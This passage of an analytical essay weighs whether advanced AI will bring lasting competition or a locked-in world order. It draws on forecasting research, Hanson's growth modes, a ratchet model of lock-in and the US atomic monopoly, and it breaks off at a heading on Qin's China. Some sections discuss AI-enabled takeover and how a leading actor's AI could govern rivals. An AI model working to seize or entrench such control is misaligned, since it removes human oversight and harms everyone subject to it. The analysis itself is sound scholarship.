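# Will Advanced AI Systems Keep Competing, or Will One Order Lock In? How Long-Range Forecasts Should Decide

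## Competition, lock-in and default assumptions

Long-range forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) predict what the world will be like decades, centuries or millions of years after machines take over most human work. Much of the disagreement among them is about whether the states, companies and AI systems that hold power will keep competing indefinitely, or whether one actor, agreement or set of values will become fixed for a very long time. Philosophers and economists argued about this well before the current generation of AI systems, drawing on evolutionary theory, international relations and probability theory.

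Two forecasters can both expect AI systems to run most of the economy and still disagree about whether competition will last. One expects rivalry to continue indefinitely, as AI-run firms and states copy each other's best ideas, leaders overreach, challengers appear, and whoever is on top in one century is gone by the next. The other expects some government, company or coalition to get far enough ahead to suppress its rivals and hand enforcement to machines that do not age. The order it establishes would then last longer than any civilisation has so far.

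Both views have defenders, and some people think either could be right. In the comments on *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, a scenario posted on the forum LessWrong, one participant saw plausible abstract arguments both for competition so intense that nobody can do anything except keep up and for a lock-in that nobody can change. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, bases the five scenarios in its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* on two variables, one of which is whether advanced AI is developed by a single dominant actor or several competing ones.

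### What the terms mean

Persistent competition is a future in which several independent actors keep vying for resources and influence, and none can permanently stop the others. A world with one ruler and lively markets does not qualify, because the ruler could close the markets. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* similarly distinguishes competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as elections, from the kind that matters here, which emerges from uncoordinated actions and serves no overall purpose.

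A world without rivals at the top is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that kept the peace and otherwise stayed out of sight. Even a moral code could count, if enough agents followed it and enforced it on one another. A singleton can also contain many people and groups with conflicting goals, as a liberal state does today. But a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

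Many forecasts of how a world of rivals could become a singleton rely on a decisive threshold, a level of capability, lead or control past which rivals can no longer catch up or resist. The best-known version is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. RAND's report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes the economic version as a regime in which the gap between leader and follower keeps widening, so the threshold need not be a score on some measure of technology. On that account, even a small lead can be decisive if it helps the leader extend it, while imitation can erode a large one. Anyone who claims that a threshold exists therefore has to name the quantity that matters and explain why rivals could not cross the same threshold a little later.

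"Lock-in" is the most ambiguous of these terms, because social scientists already use it for something weaker. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies it to technologies that persist because of sunk costs, organisational routines and the difficulty of getting everyone to switch at once. Early choices about AI, such as whether developers publish a model's trained parameters or keep them private, may have lasting effects of this sort. But this kind of lock-in mostly makes change difficult, and a large enough shock can still overcome it.

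The long-range debate needs a stronger notion of lock-in, and the most widely used one comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost all human work at least as well or as cheaply as people.) In their definition, a feature of the world that matters for the long run becomes locked in at a certain time if its eventual outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and is much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. Human extinction is one of their examples.

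Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say lock-in happens when an imagined observer's uncertainty shrinks. This observer has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows far more than we do, but still treats things like the weather as chance. The three use this observer because, if the uncertainty were ours, a good enough forecast would count as a lock-in event.

They worry most about a special case, global value lock-in, in which the values that powerful actors might adopt narrow from a wide range to a much smaller subset. After that, all powerful actors hold values from the subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. They also use the term for a lock-in that eventually ends, provided that it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the long-run future is.

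This definition differs from an earlier one by the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Ord's definition leaves out a ruler who could change everything tomorrow but never will. The philosopher William MacAskill, who regards such rulers as a central case, prefers the definition based on uncertainty. But he also points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that it is imprecise, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". The definition also does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society as it is from the settled opinion of people who have thought for a very long time.

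### Two routes to fixed values

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) distinguishes two ways that values could stop changing. One power might take over and prevent any departure from its own values, or competition might continue without anyone taking over until the fittest values are the most common.

Lock-in through takeover requires one party to win and then stay the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could help the winner stay the same, and that the constitution of a global government with no outside rivals might last for an extremely long time.

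Competition can lead to lock-in without a winner. In an economy of fixed size, two groups of AI-run firms might start with equal shares. One group reinvests everything, while the other spends a little on art or its founders' favourite causes, so the ratio between their shares moves 1% a year in favour of the reinvestors. After 500 years the reinvestors would hold more than 99% of the economy, although nobody planned it. This requires the same trait to stay advantageous for long enough, which is less likely while new technologies keep changing what works. Assadi notes that such rapid change leaves selection too little time to favour one set of institutions over the others. If technology eventually stagnates, however, he thinks competition could settle into an equilibrium that lasts indefinitely.

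The routes also differ in how much early events matter. A takeover preserves whatever the winner happened to want, so a different winner would have meant a different future, whereas selection tends to produce the same result from many starting points. A forecast that "values will become fixed" is therefore not very informative unless the forecaster specifies the route.

Bostrom's definition makes the distinction between competition and lock-in a little less clear, since he allows that a singleton could form if all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same goals. Whether selection would produce a singleton this way depends on the goals. Survivors that all want to protect the same forests can act as one, but survivors that each want more copies of themselves have strong reason to fight even though their values are identical.

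### Rivals that never change

Competition and lock-in can coexist. Suppose that three powers emerge from the transition to advanced AI. Each has written a constitution and built AI systems to enforce it at home, including on its own police and army, so that no coup or election can alter the basic rules. Suppose also that holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, a condition that scholars of international relations call defence dominance. None of the three can therefore conquer the others. They trade, spy, compete for influence and race each other to new resources, perhaps for a million years.

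This world has no singleton, and competition persists, but every powerful actor's values come from a set of three, and nobody expects a fourth. That is global value lock-in by the definition above. MacAskill describes both features of this world: countries that fix their own institutions without ruling the world, and a stable balance of power under defence dominance. He says the starting distribution of resources would then matter enormously, because the initial holders could keep what they had. His most extreme example is space, where the first owners of star systems might never lose them. He also concedes that defensive advantages have been temporary so far. Castles and trenches favoured the defender only until attackers found a way past them.

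The early settlement of space could even lock competition in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that if many independent groups sent colonies in different directions, global coordination could become permanently infeasible. They count this as a lock-in event, in which the absence of a singleton becomes permanent.

Competition could also end without values being locked in. A singleton might hold elections, allow internal debate and revise its values every generation. A world dictator might give up power. Ending competition and fixing values are separate steps, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

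### Defaults, priors and evidence

Nobody has observed an economy run by AI, so forecasts depend heavily on the default assumption, which is what a forecaster assumes before seeing any specific evidence. People usually arrive at one by looking at similar cases. To judge whether a company with an early lead in AI will shut out its rivals for good, a forecaster might collect earlier technological leads and calculate what share ended that way. The earlier leads are the reference class, and the share is the base rate. The base rate can serve as the prior, which is the probability the forecaster gives to the claim before considering evidence about this particular company.

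The Bayes factor is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by the Bayes factor gives the odds after seeing the evidence.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1 in 20 leads in the reference class ended in permanent exclusion, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. The forecaster then learns that the company's lead has grown for three years running. If 60% of the leads that ended in exclusion grew like this, and only 10% of the others did, the Bayes factor is 6. The new odds are 6 to 19, or a probability of 24%, so this lead will probably not end in permanent exclusion, even though the evidence for it is fairly strong.

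Suppose a colleague objects to the reference class, arguing that permanent exclusion is so unusual that 1 in 1,000 is a more sensible starting point. The same evidence then gives odds of 6 to 999, or a probability of about 0.6%. She would need a Bayes factor of 999 to reach even odds, while the first forecaster needs 19. They interpret the evidence identically, but their probabilities differ by a factor of 40 purely because they chose different cases to count. The choice matters just as much for people who expect endless competition. Rivalries that each lasted a few centuries can support a prior about the next few centuries, but they provide very little evidence about the next million years.

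### Defaults about states and defaults about processes

The rule "expect more of the same" can apply to a state of the world, in which case today's leading powers will still be leading, or to a process, in which case powers will keep rising and falling. These two defaults barely differ over a single year, but they contradict each other over five centuries, because today's leaders will not last that long if powers keep rising and falling.

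Extrapolating from history can also lead a forecaster to predict the end of competition. Bostrom argues that the long trend towards larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, points to a singleton, which he considers more likely than not. *The Time of Perils* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from theories of international relations, several of which imply that humanity will probably unify under a world system of governance if it avoids extinction. The weakness of the trend argument is that the last step, from several top-level powers to one, has never happened. Bostrom is more guarded about evolution, and in *The Future of Human Evolution* he says there is no strong reason for or against assuming that, unguided, it leads somewhere terrible by default.

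MacAskill offers a different reply to people who expect the flux of history to continue. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in a slot. The analogy shows that past flux does not guarantee future flux, but not that history will settle. The ball settles because friction slows it down, so the argument needs to identify something that would slow historical change. MacAskill suggests that rulers could stop ageing, major new inventions could end, and outsiders could no longer interfere. Each of these predictions needs its own evidence.

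Another argument against endless competition is purely arithmetical. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. Even a small chance adds up over the periods these forecasts cover. If it is 5% per century, competition has slightly less than an even chance of surviving 14 centuries and about a 0.6% chance of surviving 100.

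But this argument assumes that the chance of a takeover is the same every century. If the chance starts at 5% and halves every century, the probability that competition never ends is about 90%. A forecaster who expects endless competition could therefore say that the danger of a takeover will fade, perhaps as civilisation spreads out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that if the stable states that look possible now ever become permanently very unlikely, then something has already stabilised. The forecaster is claiming that one feature of the far future, the absence of a winner, is predictable, and has to explain why.

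Anyone forecasting either continued competition or lock-in has to answer three questions. Which default assumption is reasonable when the past supports several? What could end competition, and has anything come close before? If competition did end, would the resulting order last for millions of years, or only until the next upheaval?

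## Tetlock's 25-year forecasts and what a default assumption is worth

Researchers have tested some default assumptions against what happened. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent decades collecting experts' predictions about politics and comparing them with simple rules, such as "nothing will change". For his best-known experiment, he gathered about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, on questions such as whether inflation would rise or war would break out in Korea. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than rules that automatically predicted more of the same.

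Formal statistical models beat both the experts and the simple rules, by a wide margin according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. These models predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities, so they describe change as well as the current state. But most of the questions were about the next one to five years, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasts for later decades.

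In a 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on longer horizons and found very little to learn from. Most arguments about whether long-range forecasting works were anecdotal. Old forecasts were often too vague to score and rarely included probabilities. Muehlhauser points out that even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if nobody reliably measures the variable any more.

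Most old forecasts also lack a simple rule to compare them with, so it is hard to tell whether an accurate one reflects insight or an easy question. One example, from the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is a 1980 prediction that the world's population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Assuming steady growth of 1.8% a year, roughly the rate of the 1970s, would have given 6.4 billion, which is almost as close.

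### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock had also asked a few experts for 25-year forecasts, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen people had taken part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible secessions and border changes.

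Four of the forecasters in 1988 were specialists on nuclear weapons. In 1997, 11 were specialists on nuclear weapons and nine on borders. The researchers compared these specialists with the other participants, who were well-educated generalists.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

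The researchers also scored two simple rules. The no-change rule gave every change a probability of zero. The base-rate rule gave every case a probability equal to how often that kind of change turned out to happen, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Average Brier score | No-change rule | Base-rate rule | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
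| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over five years, the nuclear specialists did no better than the no-change rule, because only 2% of the cases changed. Over 25 years, the rule's error was more than twice theirs. On average, the specialists gave a 72% chance to the countries that became declared nuclear powers in that time (India, Pakistan and North Korea), while the generalists gave them 52%. The specialists also gave lower probabilities to the countries that did not, so they were not just predicting proliferation everywhere.

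Specialists on borders had no such advantage. They beat both simple rules, but so did the generalists, and by about as much.

In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) measured how well forecasters distinguished cases that changed from cases that did not. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen case that changed had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case that did not. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone guessing at random scores 0.5. On nuclear questions, specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 to 0.97 between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, and generalists' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from about 0.86 to 0.75.

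The follow-up adopts an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who thinks expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. A country needs certain technology and strong motives to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists can check for both. Borders change for so many different local reasons that expertise helps less.

Tetlock's results are evidence that people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they say they posed easy questions in a placid period of history. The samples were also small. By extending the trend in the errors beyond 25 years, they projected that forecasts about borders would become no better than always answering 50% after a little more than 50 years. That projection is very rough because it rests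 on only three time horizons.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 25 years. The nuclear specialists gave an average of 11% and the generalists 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. But Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 against 0.73. A good record of forecasting ordinary changes therefore provides little assurance about rare events with enormous consequences, such as an AI-enabled takeover.

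### How a "no change" default weakens

About 23% of the border cases changed within 25 years, close to what a 1% chance of change each year would produce. That 1% is not a reliable rate for borders in general, because the researchers picked places where trouble was plausible, and nearly half of the changes came in the first five years. But it is useful for showing what happens to a default assumption over longer periods.

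If an arrangement has the same chance *f* of ending every year, the probability that it survives *T* years is (1 − *f*)^*T*. If *f* is 1%, it has a 90% chance of surviving 10 years, a 37% chance of surviving 100, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. Someone who always predicts "no change" will therefore be right nine times out of ten over a decade but almost never over a millennium, even though the yearly risk is the same.

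People tend to underestimate how quickly a yearly risk adds up. If the yearly risk is constant, a forecaster who sees a 20% chance of change within five years should see a 67% chance within 25. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who gave at least a 10% chance of change in the first five years raised their later estimates by less than this calculation requires, possibly because they stayed too close to their first number.

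The default weakens more slowly if the forecaster does not know the yearly chance of change. Suppose that chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The arrangement then has about a 45% chance of surviving 1,000 years, almost entirely because the yearly chance might be 0.01%. So "no change" can be a reasonable default even over a millennium, but only if the forecaster has reason to think the yearly chance might be that low.

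The forecast that several independent powers will remain is also a "no change" forecast. To estimate how likely a takeover is, a forecaster has to study how powers rise, fall and absorb one another, and the default then becomes an assumption about that process.

### Extrapolating a process: Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) provides a well-known example of such a default. It fits a model to estimates of total world economic output over two million years. In the model, history consists of a few "growth modes", and in each mode output doubles at a steady rate until a much faster mode takes over.

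In Hanson's preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. Under industry it doubles every 6.3 years, although the whole economy was then doubling only about every 15 years because, in the model, the transition to industry was still under way. Each mode of growth was more than 100 times faster than the one before. If the next mode brings a similar jump, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and Hanson suggested that this could begin within a century.

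Someone who assumed "no change" would have predicted that output would keep doubling about every 15 years. Hanson assumed instead that the pattern of jumps would continue. That makes his forecast far more dramatic, although it extrapolates from the past just as much.

But the pattern rests on only two jumps between human economies, plus a third that Hanson gets by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. The result also depends on the choice of model. A simpler one, which adds four growth modes together, fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to four years.

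Hanson's estimates also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, in June 1998, he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. By December 2000 he expected days, though he wrote that the evidence only "weakly suggests" a new mode. The timing is no more certain, since the version with doubling times in weeks implied that the new mode should have arrived by 1976 or 1996.

A different process could explain the same history. Open Philanthropy describes models in which more ideas lead to more output, which supports more people, who have more ideas. This feedback made growth speed up until about 1880, when people began to have fewer children as output increased. Since about 1900, growth has been roughly constant. If this is right, the dates of earlier jumps matter less than whether something restores the feedback. AI could restore it if more output could buy more machines that produce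 ideas.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a post on LessWrong, raises a more basic objection. Hanson had argued that, if past trends continue, the transition to an AI economy will last roughly a decade, which would leave time to notice problems. The post compares this with asking whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth. Anyone answering that question would work out what the explosion does before considering whether the usual length of economic transitions was relevant. Similarly, before applying a trend to an unprecedented event, a forecaster must understand the event well enough to know that the trend applies, and by then the trend may add very little.

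Hanson replied in the comments that his critics called his rates arbitrary but had no other basis for estimating them. This is a fair point about timing, because we cannot tell from a causal story about superintelligent AI alone whether a transition will take a month or ten years. But his reply does not show when a trend applies. Even a perfect forecast of growth would not show whether competition will last, since an economy that doubled every two weeks could have one ruler or many competing powers.

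### The ratchet argument

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, thinks lock-in may be easier to enter than to leave. In a passage of *Weak point in "most important century"*, an essay in which he admits his thinking on the subject is underdeveloped, he argues that societies opposed to lock-in will get "ever more chances" to change their minds, while a society that wants it might need only a few years to make its order last indefinitely.

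This argument rests on two claims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the first, that a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state makes entering one almost certain eventually. The second is that a locked-in world will not open up again. A simple model shows how much the argument depends on the second claim. Its numbers are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the chance of locking in or of opening up again.

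Suppose that the world is always in one of two states. In the open state, rivals compete, and each year there is a chance *a* that one order locks in. In the locked state, each year there is a chance *b* that the order breaks down and competition resumes. If *p* is the probability that the world is locked this year, the probability for next year is

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

The first term covers locked worlds that stay locked, and the second covers open worlds that lock in. Over time *p* settles at the value where entries and exits balance, so that (1 − *p*)*a* = *pb*. Solving for *p* gives the long-run share of time that the world spends locked in:

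*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 0.1% and *b* is 0.01%, the world is locked in about 91% of the time. Competition lasts 1,000 years on average before an order locks in, and that order lasts 10,000. If *a* and *b* are equal, the share is 50%, whether both are one in a thousand or one in a million. If *a* is 0.01% and *b* is 0.1%, so that breakdown is ten times as likely as lock-in, the share falls to 9%.

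In a pure ratchet, *b* is zero, so the long-run share is 100% for any constant *a* above zero, and the size of *a* affects only how long competition lasts. The dispute is therefore about *b*. Two forecasters could agree about the yearly chance of a takeover and still disagree about the distant future, because one thinks the resulting order could never fall and the other thinks it would eventually fall like every order before it.

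The long-run share is a poor guide to the near future, though. If the world starts in the open state, with *a* at 0.1% and *b* at 0.01%, the chance that it is locked in is only 9% after a century and 61% after 1,000 years. So someone could accept the whole ratchet argument and still expect the next century to be competitive.

An order that lasts 10,000 years also falls far short of global value lock-in, which has to last at least millions of years. To have a 50% chance of surviving even one million years, an order needs a yearly chance of breakdown below about 1 in 1.4 million.

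No historical record could establish a number that small. An empire with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of breakdown would have a 95% chance of lasting 5,000 years. If the yearly chance were 1 in a billion, it would almost certainly last that long. The Bayes factor between the two is only about 1.05, so a record of 5,000 unbroken years would barely help to tell them apart. Support for a tiny *b* has to come from an account of what could bring the order down and how the order would prevent each of those things. Karnofsky gives such an account for several causes of change, but thinks technology is less likely to remove competition between societies.

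The model also assumes that *a* stays constant. If *a* falls fast enough, competition might last even when *b* is zero, but a slow fall only delays lock-in. Suppose the chance of lock-in is 1 in 1,001 in the first year, 1 in 1,002 in the second, and so on. The probability that competition survives *N* years is then 1,000/(1,000 + *N*), which is 50% after 1,000 years and only 0.1% after a million.

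In the earlier example, the chance of lock-in started at 5% and halved every century. The chances across all future centuries added up to a small number, so competition would probably last forever. A forecaster who expects endless competition, but accepts that a locked-in order would never break down, needs a reason to think the chance of lock-in will fall that fast.

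## The American atomic monopoly and other leads between states

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons for four years, from its first test on July 16, 1945, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on August 29, 1949. It dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945. Bostrom uses the episode in his argument about leading AI projects, and it is probably the best historical test of whether a state with an enormous technological lead will turn it into lasting control. The United States did not, but some of the reasons were specific to early atomic bombs.

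### The size of the stockpile

For most of the monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. The official figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The last column gives the higher count from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Weapons (official) | Total yield in megatons (official) | Weapons (Gartner) |
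|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

The two series give different numbers, but in both the stockpile more than tripled in 1948. Even the lower series may overstate how many bombs were ready for use. In April 1947, the United States probably had parts for only seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

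Hardly anyone knew this. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, who had written most of the law on atomic energy. He complained that only a few officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

The United States built its huge arsenal after its atomic monopoly had ended. By the official count, it had 2,422 weapons in 1955 and 22,229 in 1961, when the Soviet Union could already retaliate.

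### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

American officials tried to forecast how long their atomic monopoly would last. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects their forecasts, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces those of the CIA.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project | September 1945 | In 7 to 10 years, at a normal peacetime pace |
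| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | In about 6 years |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | In about 5 years |
| CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

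On August 24, 1949, five days before the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA repeated its estimate that the Soviets would have a bomb in 1953. President Harry Truman had thought they would "never" match the American achievement, according to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*.

Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to predict later dates for the first Soviet bomb, and were further from the truth. Groves knew that an Anglo-American trust had bought up 97% of the world's known uranium, which most people believed was rare. He also thought the Soviet economy was too damaged to build a nuclear industry. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles but failed to foresee how far Stalin would go to overcome them. Stalin could take resources from an impoverished population, seize factories in Eastern Europe and send prospectors across Central Asia.

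The CIA's analysts also trusted the uranium monopoly too much. In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except to make uranium metal, and Steury reports calculations that the Soviets could have been making up to 60 tons of uranium a month.

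The analysts dismissed this because prewar geological surveys implied that the Soviets did not have enough ore, but the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains. The United States had correctly identified ore as a bottleneck, but it overestimated its control over the supply and then discounted evidence that the Soviets had another source.

### Plans to use the monopoly

Some people wanted to use these years to prevent nuclear competition. On June 14, 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American representative to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for international control. He opened by describing the choice as one "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

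Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere and inspected countries. No state could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its bombs only once these controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to losing its veto, and the negotiations failed.

The plan would have ended competition over one technology by agreement and left states to compete over everything else. It had wide support, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, caution that support for such radical schemes can be "tenuous and cynical". A government can endorse international control in public while expecting its rival to refuse.

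The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the monopoly to create a world government. In an article from October 1945, he proposed an American-led confederation that the Soviet Union would have to join. If it still refused after time for reflection, he thought war would be justified and an excuse for it would be easy to find. He expected that once the Soviets had joined or been defeated, the confederation could end any later war with a few atomic bombs. If he was right, the confederation would have been a singleton.

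By May 1948, the Soviets had rejected the Baruch Plan. In a letter that month, Russell (1948) predicted that a war would leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries", but still thought the war would be worthwhile, because "Communism must be wiped out, and world government must be established."

Scholars disagree about whether this amounted to advocating preventive war. The philosopher David Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell proposed a conditional threat that he hoped would prevent war. Perkins (1994) similarly separates the claim that the West should attack from the claim that it should attack if the Soviets refuse its terms. But the difference matters less if the threatened party is unlikely to give in, and Russell wrote in his letter that he did not expect the Soviets to yield without war.

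Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he proposed to invite the Soviets and, if they declined, start without them and keep trying to win them over. His plan involved no threat of war, but it let the most important rival stay out as long as it chose.

### Why the lead did not become lasting control

The United States probably lacked the military means to carry out Russell's plan. In the early years, a B-29 bomber carried a single atomic bomb (Norris 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). Military planners also lacked good information about targets. A later war plan listed 123 target areas, but the Air Force had enough material to strike only 60 of them.

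In May 1949, a committee under Air Force general Hubert Harmon completed *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, the first systematic estimate of what an atomic attack would do to the Soviet Union. The *Harmon Report* covered attacks on 70 cities with 28 million inhabitants. It estimated that the first offensive could kill up to 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties. It concluded that this would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' hold on power, and that Soviet industry could recover, although follow-up attacks might worsen the damage. These conclusions are plausible, since the Soviet Union had recently won a war that killed more than 20 million of its people.

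The Soviet army could have retaliated without atomic bombs. Military strategists told Russell that neither air power nor atomic weapons could stop it from overrunning Western Europe as far as the English Channel. So even if an American attack had succeeded, the United States might have lost the allies it was trying to protect.

Truman was also reluctant to use the bomb again. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) writes that the secretary of defence asked Truman for military custody of the bombs on July 21, 1948, early in the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Truman replied that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and other unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that the bombs would stay with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

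Much of the evidence for what Truman said at such meetings comes from the diary of David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission and opposed the military's request. But the decision supports Lilienthal's account. In a *Q&A* interview with Thomas (2026), Wellerstein traces Truman's aversion to 1945. He argues that Truman learned only after the attack that Hiroshima was a city and had no warning of the second bombing.

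In September 1948, Truman told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to order an atomic attack, but would do so if necessary. A Soviet invasion of Western Europe might have led him to order one, so his reluctance is better evidence that he would not have started a war to create a world government than that he would never have used the bomb again.

All of this would have mattered less if the monopoly had lasted for decades. Several highly placed Soviet agents had passed on details of the American project, and captured German scientists helped to produce uranium. The Soviets also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started. But Soviet physicists had begun their own work during the war, and the slowest tasks were finding uranium and building an industry to process it, which stolen designs could not replace. Better American security might therefore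 have extended the monopoly, but probably not indefinitely.

American leads kept disappearing after 1949. Norris lists several later advances, including the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads and more accurate missiles, and says the Soviet Union eventually matched them all.

### What would carry over to an AI lead

Whether a temporary lead becomes permanent depends partly on how long rivals need to catch up and how long the leader needs to turn its lead into control. The Soviets took four years to catch up. According to the Harmon committee, the United States did not have the means to force a surrender even near the end of that period. AI could shorten both times, and it is hard to say which it would shorten more.

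Scarcity might limit an AI leader less than it limited the United States, which had to make nuclear material for each bomb. A developer can copy a trained AI system at almost no cost, but the copies need chips and electricity to run, so a leader with few computers could have the best system in the world and be unable to use it widely. Control over chips could then matter as much as control over uranium did, and the leader could overestimate that control just as the United States did.

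The limits of bombing may not apply to AI either. An atomic bomb can destroy a city, but it cannot search a country for secret laboratories, collect its taxes or police its streets. AI systems might be able to do much of that work. If so, a state that leads in AI might occupy and govern its rivals' territory, which the United States could not realistically do in the Soviet Union. But the AI would also need robots, weapons or human supporters to enforce its orders.

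Espionage could help rivals even more than it did in the 1940s. A trained AI model is a set of files that a thief with enough computers could start using immediately, whereas a country that stole a bomb design still had to build reactors and factories. Independent development also seems likely to matter for AI, and a leader would have to stay ahead of many rivals. Gordin points out that Americans in 1945 had only one serious rival to worry about, while forecasters of AGI have to consider many organisations with their own secrets.

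Political restraint is the hardest to count on. Truman's aversion came from both his own experience and the nature of the weapon, and another president might have felt differently. If an AI leader could gain control by buying companies, influencing elections or offering protection, it might never face a decision as shocking as whether to destroy a city. Rivals may also be slower to resist a lead that does not look like a threat.

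The United States did not try to seize control while it had an atomic monopoly. Its restraint is evidence about whether leaders will seize control when they have the chance, but weaker evidence about whether they would succeed, because it doesn't show that an attempt would have failed.

### Qin's conquest of China

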